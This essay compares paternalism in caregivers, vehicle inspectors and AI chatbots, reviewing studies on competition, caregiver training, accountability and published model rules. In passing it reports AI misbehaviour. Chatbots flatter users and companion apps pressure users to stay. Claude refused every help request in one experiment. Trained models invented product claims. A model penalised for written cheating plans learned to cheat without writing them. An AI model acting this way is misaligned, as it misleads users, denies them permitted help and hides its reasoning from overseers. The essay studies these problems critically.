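Vehicle inspectors, like doctors and teachers, have to decide whether to tell a client something unwelcome, though they aren't caregivers. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. Drivers want their cars to pass, and a garage that fails a car may lose years of repair work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

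Other findings in the study fit the idea that fear of losing customers made garages lenient. Competition increased leniency most for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition more than established ones. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less.

However, each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by less than 0.1 percentage points, from 93 per cent. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), who give this figure in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, argue that New York had so many garages that one more made little difference. They studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area and about half the areas had only one. Using over 15 million inspections of older cars, they compared pass rates at existing firms before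 and after a new competitor arrived.

A new competitor raised the overall pass rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so firms rejected half as many polluting cars as before. The increase was largest where a firm had had no competitor. It began at least two quarters before the newcomer opened, apparently because firms wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, they too found almost no effect.

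The Chilean study is the more convincing of the two because it follows the same firms and cars over time. Governments added competitors mainly where the number of cars was growing, but that growth would not easily explain why the same cars began to pass more often. The leniency harmed the public through air pollution, which rose by about 20 per cent after a competitor arrived. Accidents did not noticeably increase, although firms had become more lenient about safety too. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers may learn about a fault even when the car passes, then repair it later or drive more carefully.

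Healthcare can involve both kinds of competition at once. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Jason Snyder of liver-transplant centres, whose patients compete for scarce organs. Centres facing competition exaggerated how ill some patients were by admitting them to intensive care unnecessarily, which moved them up the queue. Each centre served its own patients by doing this, but because other centres did the same, patients gained almost nothing overall. Like the parents in the model, the centres did too much because the people in their care were rivals.

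### Which kind of competition AI companies face

AI companies are in much the same position as the garages. They need people to choose their product, but most of those people aren't competing with one another for a prize the company must help them win. Someone who asks about a rash or a quarrel with a sister can switch to a rival's chatbot within a minute if the answer is unhelpful.

The exceptions arise when the buyer and the user are different people. Suppose a company sells an AI exam tutor to parents whose children are competing for university places. The company has to please the parents, who may want the tutor to set extra exercises and report every idle minute. Competition for clients would then produce a tutor that controls the child to satisfy the parents. The same could happen with software that schools buy for pupils or employers buy for staff.

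For ordinary chatbots, competition should discourage faults that users notice and dislike, such as refusals and lectures. Flattery is much harder to notice, and in experiments, Cheng and Hall and their colleagues found that people who receive it tend to come back. Competition could therefore reduce paternalism while increasing manipulation.

The comparison with garages is imperfect. A driver who gets an undeserved pass knows roughly what has happened, and other people breathe the fumes, whereas a user may not realize that praise is undeserved and bears much of the harm. The comparison works better for requests that a user knows to be risky, such as one for a drug that a careful doctor would not prescribe. A flattering chatbot can attract users who aren't looking for leniency, because they may enjoy it more than another without being able to tell why.

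Events so far mostly fit the prediction. Medical disclaimers became rarer as more companies entered the market, and OpenAI promised to relax its restrictions after adults complained that they made ChatGPT less useful. But better training also reduces needless refusals, and users who complain don't necessarily switch to a competitor. Competition also hasn't made all models equally compliant. In Lee's experiment, Claude refused requests that two rivals nearly always granted.

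Companion apps are the hardest to reconcile with the prediction. They compete with one another, and users easily notice when a chatbot grabs them by the arm or begs them to stay. Yet five of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested produced such replies. One possible reason is that users who have spent months with a character can't take it to another app. The garages in New York were less lenient when their customers were unlikely to leave. If chatbots are similar, competition protects casual users from pressure much better than it protects attached ones.

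### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether models become less honest when developers train them to win people over. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions of every text, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the version most of the simulated people preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

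Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for deception and other harms. The table shows the results of the second method. An untrained model would win 50 per cent of contests against itself.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won against the untrained model | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Pitches that misrepresent the product, before and after | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections: contests won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
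| Statements with disinformation, before and after | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media: contests won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Posts with disinformation, before and after | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour, before and after | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

Deception usually increased, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. This detail may have made the pitch more vivid, and the simulated customers had no way to find out that the model had made it up.

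The paper's summary makes the results sound more dramatic than they are. It reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media, but that figure is for Qwen, whose disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts became more popular. The summary also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but the gain is Llama's and the disinformation is Qwen's. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent, so the conclusion still holds, but the paired figures don't show how much honesty is lost for a given gain in success.

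Simulated audiences limit what the experiment can show, but El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, at least for one model and one task, but not that the false claims were the reason. Real customers also return a case that turns out not to be silicone and leave bad reviews, which would punish some lies that the simulation rewarded. Flattery and bad personal advice would be harder to punish, because users may never recognise them.

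The link to competition is also looser than the title suggests. Each model competed with another version of its own message, not with a rival company's product. A company with no rivals could train a model the same way, and in Williams and colleagues' experiment, training with simulated users taught a model to deceive without any competition. Competition does give companies a reason to train this way, because a company that decides against it may lose users to one that uses it.

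Researchers could test that part by giving people a choice of two chatbots over several weeks and letting each chatbot's developer adjust it to win users back. They would need to count refusals, flattery and commands separately. If competition affects chatbots as it seems to affect garages, refusals and commands should fall while flattery rises. A second group of users could see each chatbot's record of accuracy before choosing. If flattery no longer won users back in that group, its success in the first group would be due to users' lack of information rather than a fixed preference for being flattered.

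### Release deadlines

Rivals also put pressure on a company's timetable. A deadline affects how carefully the company checks a model more than what it wants the model to do. A hurried aide buttons a resident's cardigan because that is quicker, but a rushed release doesn't reduce the time a model has for its users, so the developers' hurry alone won't make it take over their tasks.

Public evidence about haste at AI companies is hard to interpret. The claim that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o is still only an allegation in lawsuits. The April 2025 update is better documented. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve it measured sycophancy, so running them for another month would not have revealed the problem. More time might still have let the company follow up on its expert testers' doubts.

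A company that rushes its testing will probably still catch over-refusal but may miss flattery and dependence. A developer can put XSTest's safe questions to a new model in an afternoon and count how many it refuses. It takes weeks to find out whether people become dependent on the model or whether it feeds a delusion over hundreds of messages.

Deadlines can have the opposite effect when a company has to fix a fault quickly. Blocking every conversation that contains certain words takes less time than training a model to respond well to them, so the company may choose to block, and harmless users will then get more refusals. Both effects differ from what happened in the experiments, where deadlines written into models' instructions made the models break rules.

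A company can also choose to delay a release, but delay alone doesn't make a chatbot less overbearing. The extra weeks would affect flattery and dependence only if the company used some of them to study how people fare after long use. If it used them to build filters against misuse, the new version could refuse more or fewer harmless requests, depending on how well the filters distinguished them from dangerous ones.

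## What makes caregivers less controlling, and whether it carries over to AI

Extra time before release makes a chatbot less overbearing only if its developer knows what to change. Researchers have mostly tried to make human caregivers less controlling by training them. Others have studied how superiors and courts judge caregivers, which training doesn't change.

### Training teachers to support autonomy

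A 2011 meta-analysis by Su and Reeve combined 19 studies of programmes that taught teachers and other professionals to support people's autonomy. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of self-determination-theory-based interventions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the programmes' average effect on the people trained as 0.63 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person was more supportive than about 74 per cent of untrained people.

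The training had larger effects on trainees than on experienced professionals, and worked best in short laboratory sessions. With so few studies, these differences may be due to chance. But a trainee in a laboratory has no head teacher asking for results, so the average effect may overstate what training would do for someone under pressure.

Later trials took place in schools. In *Learning how to become an autonomy-supportive teacher begins with perspective taking*, Reeve and Cheon (2024) randomly assigned 28 physical education teachers in Seoul to attend a workshop or carry on as usual. Teachers at the workshop learned to give reasons instead of commands, and to accept students' complaints about a task instead of arguing with them. The 28 teachers' 1,566 students filled in the same questionnaire four times during the school year.

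Students of the trained teachers first noticed their teachers trying harder to see lessons from the students' side. Later they reported that their teachers controlled them less and supported their interests more, and by the end of the year they felt freer and more capable. Reeve and Cheon conclude that perspective taking comes first, since teachers can't support interests they don't know about. The experiment randomly assigned only the workshop, so it is better evidence that the workshop changed the teachers than that the changes have to happen in this order.

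Researchers had completed 38 controlled trials of such training by late 2020, many of them in Korean physical education classes. Students noticed more autonomy support in 35 of the 37 trials where they were asked. Outside observers generally saw larger improvements than students did, perhaps because teachers make more effort when someone is watching. Researchers had checked whether the new style lasted a year or more in only two studies, and in both it did. But physical education teachers probably face less pressure over test scores than mathematics teachers, so these trials provide little evidence on whether training still works under the pressure that made Flink's teachers controlling.

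The benefit to students is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues reviewed 36 studies outside physical education, including some that trained parents or worked with students directly. Students' sense of autonomy rose by 1.14 standard deviations in studies with a comparison group, but by only 0.19 in studies that just compared students before and after. This is odd because studies without a comparison group usually exaggerate benefits. Motivation tends to decline as children get older, which could hide some of the benefit in the before-and-after studies, or a few extreme results may have inflated the 1.14 figure. Both estimates are positive, but they are too far apart to show how much students gain.

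The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to train or instruct the model in how to help. Reeve and Cheon note that workshops which only explain autonomy support achieve the least, and that teachers need to practise specific skills. Similarly, models gave suicidal people safer answers when clinicians' instructions explained how to respond, but not when the instructions only named the problem.

Perspective taking may carry over to AI less well. A teacher who takes the students' perspective asks what they want and then adjusts the lesson. In Lee's experiment, Claude asked distressed users many questions but never helped with their requests. A developer who rewards a model for asking questions should therefore check that the user's answers change what the model does.

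### Changing what caregivers believe about people

Caregivers may also become less controlling if they expect more of the person they care for. Ntoumanis, Bengtsson and colleagues (2025), in *Candidate Antecedents of Need Supportive and Need Thwarting Interpersonal Styles*, describe a 1996 experiment by Luc Pelletier and Robert Vallerand. Pelletier and Vallerand told some supervisors that their subordinates enjoyed the task for its own sake, and others that theirs were doing it for outside reasons. The first group of supervisors were less controlling, and their subordinates became more interested and worked harder when they were free to stop.

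Information about the user also affects how a chatbot responds. Models referred clinicians to another professional less often than they referred patients, so telling a model that the user is a competent adult might reduce needless referrals. But unlike a supervisor, a model often can't verify this, and a 15-year-old can also claim to be a competent adult.

Ntoumanis and colleagues reviewed 122 studies, most of which measured everything at a single point in time. Caregivers who felt unmotivated, or whose own needs went unmet, were the most consistently controlling. A school could respond by giving teachers more say over their work. This remedy has no obvious counterpart for a chatbot, since there is little reason to think one withholds choices because it feels worn down.

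### Retraining care staff

Training can also change the dependency-support script. Baltes, Neumann and Zank (1994), in *Maintenance and Rehabilitation of Independence in Old Age*, taught staff in three institutions to encourage residents who did things for themselves. Afterwards the trained staff supported independence more often, and residents behaved more independently. The programme didn't rely on extra hours, so lack of time can't fully explain the script.

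Later results are less encouraging. In *A training intervention to reduce paternalistic care and promote autonomy*, Sánchez-Izquierdo, Santacreu and colleagues offered three one-hour sessions to staff at five Spanish nursing homes and day centres. Staff acted out tasks such as dressing a resident while coworkers looked for childish language, unexplained actions and unnecessary help. The 47 participants had volunteered, and 71 coworkers who declined served as the comparison group.

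| Measure | Trained staff, before and at 14 weeks | Untrained staff, before and at 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with paternalistic care, 1 to 4 | 2.79, 2.45 | 3.05, 3.01 |
| Listed paternalistic behaviours seen at the centre | 68%, 62% | 75%, 72% |
| Listed autonomy-promoting behaviours seen at the centre | 73%, 88% | 69%, 76% |

The study is fair evidence that a short course changes caregivers' opinions, but weak evidence that it changes care. Trained staff approved less of paternalistic care (an eta-squared of 0.09, a medium effect), but the fall in their paternalistic behaviour was small and could have been chance. They reported clearly more behaviour that promoted autonomy, but untrained staff reported somewhat more too, and the difference between the groups wasn't significant. Volunteers already favoured autonomy more at the start, and more than half of the comparison group didn't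 complete the first questionnaire after the training. An observer thought that staff and residents were doing better, but had no untrained centres to compare them with.

A stronger trial found no benefit to clients. In *Effectiveness Of A Staff Training Program To Stimulate Physical Activity In Homecare*, Metzelthin, Rooijackers and colleagues (2021) studied ten Dutch home-care teams, five of which were trained to let older people do more for themselves. After a year, the trial's 264 clients sat just as much, managed daily tasks no better and fell as often whether or not their team had been trained. Ten teams are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the trial used movement sensors and physical tests, which are less likely to show a false benefit than a questionnaire about attitudes.

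Changing caregivers' attitudes may not be enough to make them less controlling. *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, an interview study in Hunan, China, found that some assistants took over tasks even though they believed in supporting independence. They worried about safety, being held personally accountable and finishing their work before the shift ended. A course might persuade a nurse to let a patient walk, but the hospital will still count falls and ask who was responsible.

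Some programmes therefore try to change the institution as well. *A realist review of the contribution of person-centred cultures* concludes that training works best when managers receive it too and workloads are manageable. *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence* recommends continued supervision and praise for staff who have learned to break a task into steps a person with dementia can complete.

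*Implementation of Function-Focused Care in the Hospital Setting* (Resnick and Boltz, 2025) describes the largest such effort here, an American trial in 12 hospitals. In half the hospitals, a nurse worked with each unit to review its policies and surroundings, set goals for patients with dementia and mentor the staff. The other hospitals received only education. *Function-Focused Care and Its Association With Adverse Events* (Boltz, 2025) reports that patients who did more for themselves had no more falls after one or six months than those who did less. Boltz's conclusion that hospitals need not worry about falls goes a little far, because failing to find a difference doesn't rule one out. The result should still reassure managers who assume that more walking always means more falls.

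Retraining a model is in one way easier than retraining caregivers, who can decline the course, drop out or forget the lesson when they are busy. But the company still decides which version of the model to release. If it trains away flattery and then chooses its next model by users' thumbs ratings, it hasn't changed its own target. The same is true of a hospital that retrains its nurses but still counts only falls.

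### Judging the decision instead of the result

An employer can change the pressure on caregivers by asking how they reached a decision, not just how it turned out. Psychologists call the first process accountability and the second outcome accountability. A nurse who let a steady patient walk would be in trouble under outcome accountability if the patient fell. Under process accountability, the nurse would have to show that the patient's balance had been checked and the risk discussed.

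The doctor who was deciding about an extra night in hospital shows why this could help. In that example, the doctor kept the patient in whenever a complication at home would bring more than 1,500 in blame. Suppose the full blame is 3,000, but reviewers now impose it only if they think the decision was unsound. If they wrongly condemn a share *e* of sound decisions, the doctor's expected blame after a complication is 3,000*e*. The doctor sends the patient home as long as

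0.002 × (1,000 + 3,000*e*) < 5,

which holds when *e* is below one half. Reviewers can make a good many mistakes and still remove the reason for overcaution, provided the doctor believes they will usually be fair.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed decades of experiments on people who had to justify their judgments. People thought most carefully when they knew in advance that they would answer to a well-informed audience that cared how they had reached their view and whose own opinion they didn't know. They tended to say what the audience wanted to hear if they knew what that was, and to defend what they had done if they had already committed themselves. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people put less additional money into a failing product when they expected to be judged on their decision process than when they expected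 to be judged on the result.

These studies measured the quality of people's judgments, not how they treated someone in their care. A teacher who must explain how they taught a lesson would plausibly give away fewer answers than one who must produce a score, but Flink's experiment did not test this.

The main objection is that people learn to satisfy the procedure. Hospital staff took a form listing bed alarms as an instruction to use them, and patients were worse off for it. Chang and colleagues (2017) give the objection some experimental support in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be judged on their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. People judged on accuracy forecast better than those judged on reasoning, and the gap grew. People judged on reasoning were better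 at sharing useful knowledge, and those judged on both kept some of each advantage.

Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, but a nurse rarely learns whether a patient would have fallen without intervention. Process accountability therefore suits care better than the tournament suggests. The tournament still supports measuring results, as long as they include how far patients can walk.

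Developers can similarly choose whether to reward a model's reasoning or only its final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained one model to judge each step of a mathematical solution and another to judge only the final answer. When each model chose among many solutions to a problem, the first picked a correct one for 78 per cent of problems and the second for 72 per cent. Box-ticking has appeared here too. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to cheat without writing the plans down. A chatbot rewarded for reasoning that sounds respectful could likewise keep steering people while explaining itself better.

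### Safe harbours

A legal safe harbour protects someone who followed an agreed standard, even if things went badly. A doctor who skipped a needless scan because a guideline advised against it could cite the guideline in court. In principle, a safe harbour makes the reviewers in the example more predictable and so reduces *e*.

A safe harbour may have little effect on lawsuits. Kachalia and colleagues (2014) examined 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and estimated that a safe harbour would have changed the result in the doctor's favour in about 1 per cent of them. Often no guideline fitted the case, or the doctor hadn't followed the one that did. Doctors' fear of being sued doesn't closely follow their legal risk, so they might relax more than this figure implies, or not at all.

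A safe harbour also encourages the behaviour it protects. California guarantees immunity to therapists who warn both the victim and the police, which encourages them to give both warnings. If the law protected a chatbot company for showing a hotline number, we should expect its chatbot to show the number more often.

Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots tried a broader standard. It gives companies a defence against some claims if they file and follow a written policy that covers testing, the involvement of licensed therapists and putting users' safety ahead of engagement. No published study appears to show whether the law changed how the chatbots behave. A company with an excellent policy could still build a poor chatbot, so such a law would work better if it required test results. The tests would need to count needless referrals as well as missed emergencies, or companies could qualify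 for the defence by making their chatbots refuse more often.

### Published rules for models

AI companies have begun to acknowledge in writing that caution has downsides. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. It wants Claude to avoid needless warnings, lectures and condescension about people's ability to decide for themselves, and it wants people to rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, also discourages needless refusals and moralising, and has a separate rule against sycophancy.

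These documents bring the harm of a needless night in hospital back into the decision. An employee who wants to block all questions about fasting now has to argue against the company's stated policy, and outsiders can cite that policy when a model breaks it.

Showing that the documents change behaviour is much harder. Over-refusal was already falling before Anthropic published its constitution, and companies changed their training in many other ways. Lee's experiment, in which Claude refused every request for help, took place two months after publication. A fair test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the passages on overcaution and one without, and compare how they treat the same users.

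Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported in September 2026, addresses human control of models rather than controlling behavior by models. It puts human control above a model's capability and autonomy, and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. People who can switch a model off are safer from it, but it may still flatter them or refuse requests needlessly while it is on. If a rule is overcautious, a model that never works around it will be overcautious too.

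### Measuring support for users' agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether a model helps people think and decide for themselves, which counting refusals can't show. It scores models on whether they ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating users' values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning and keep social boundaries.

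The models tested gave low to moderate support, and more capable models were not consistently better. Anthropic's models had the highest overall scores but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. A company could therefore truthfully advertise the best average score even though its models had a particular weakness. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

The benchmark uses language models to simulate the users and grade the replies, so it doesn't measure whether real people become more capable. A better measure would be what people can do later without the model. Some of the benchmark's aims can also conflict with what the user wants. Encouragement to learn may help a student, but an accountant who asks for a formula at midnight may just need the formula. Insisting on teaching the accountant would be controlling, even if the aim was to support the accountant's agency.

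### A duty of loyalty to users

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that fixing the model's behaviour is not enough. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has taken on control over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange thinks developers become fiduciaries when they build assistants that invite people to rely on them for months, and so owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

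On this account, a trustee who invests a client's money in the trustee's own business breaks the duty of loyalty even if the investment does well. Likewise, a company that lets its interest in keeping users shape how its chatbot treats them is at fault even if nobody is harmed. Correcting the chatbot's flattery improves its answers, but the company still has the same conflict of interest when it makes its next decision. A written principle doesn't remove that conflict either, because it doesn't change how the company earns its money.

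Lange holds that a fiduciary should remove such a conflict, or else keep it from affecting decisions, or else stop the activity. To keep it from affecting decisions, a company could separate the staff responsible for retaining users from those who design training, record the reasons for its choices and let independent reviewers examine them. This is harder than in finance, because an adviser's commission is separate from the advice, while training a chatbot to keep people engaged lets the commercial goal shape the advice itself.

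Nobody appears to have tested whether these measures work in an AI company. Lange admits that companies might adopt token measures and claim to have complied. Critics of earlier proposals for digital fiduciaries feared that the label would displace stronger regulation. Without outside inspection, companies would probably treat a duty as one more procedure to satisfy.

### Training for long-run well-being

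In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose changing what developers reward. Every major provider would offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them, or a coach who challenges them.

Someone might ask an AI every few days whether a silent love interest is just busy. Reassurance may be reasonable each time, but over several weeks it can keep the person from facing the truth. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to train AI systems to avoid this, each requiring more resources than the last. Developers could reward features of single replies that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. They could train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out. Or they could follow up with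 users and reward whole conversations that led to less regret.

The paper is a proposal and reports no trial of such a mode. Its measures could also reward the wrong behavior, since a chatbot could reduce regret either by helping people choose better or by persuading them afterwards that they had chosen well. Independent evidence, such as whether a user still speaks to a sister after a quarrel, would make the second approach harder. It wouldn't settle what counts as a good outcome, because some people are better off out of contact with a sister.

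That leads to the charge of paternalism, since a company that trains a model for users' well-being has to decide what well-being is and may then push people towards it. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see brief reasons for any disagreement, overrule the model and leave whenever they liked. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want outsiders to audit these too. They reject adding such options to an unchanged model, because a model trained for immediate approval would keep undermining them.

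The objection mostly doesn't apply when an informed adult has chosen the arrangement. Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires that the person has not consented, and someone who picks a coach has asked for criticism. Anderson and colleagues weaken their case by comparing the chatbot to a parent who refuses a child sweets, because the parent doesn't need the child's consent. A therapist hired by an adult is a better comparison.

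Choice works less well when the company makes it for the user. Lange imagines a developer who makes an existing assistant push back more often, sincerely believes this is good for people, announces it in advance and even expects to lose business. Lange still considers the change wrong because users never authorised the company to decide how they should live. This objection doesn't apply to changes that the law requires. By this standard, OpenAI needed either a legal reason or a way for users to decline when it moved emotional conversations to another model in 2025.

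A user who can switch off a coach in a second still can't take back a resignation letter it encouraged. And if overruling the coach is easy, someone who chose it on a calm Sunday can silence it on Friday night, when it might have helped. The company could let users decide in advance how hard the coach is to switch off, for example by adding a ten-minute wait. The restriction would then be the user's own, provided the wait was short and the user could remove it later.

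The people who most need a franker mode may be the least likely to choose it, since people in the experiments by Cheng and Hall and their colleagues preferred the chatbots that flattered them. The company would be paternalistic if it turned the mode on for them, but if it leaves the choice to them, the mode may mainly help people who were already willing to hear criticism. The company could at least let everyone try both versions for a week and ask them a month later which had served them better.
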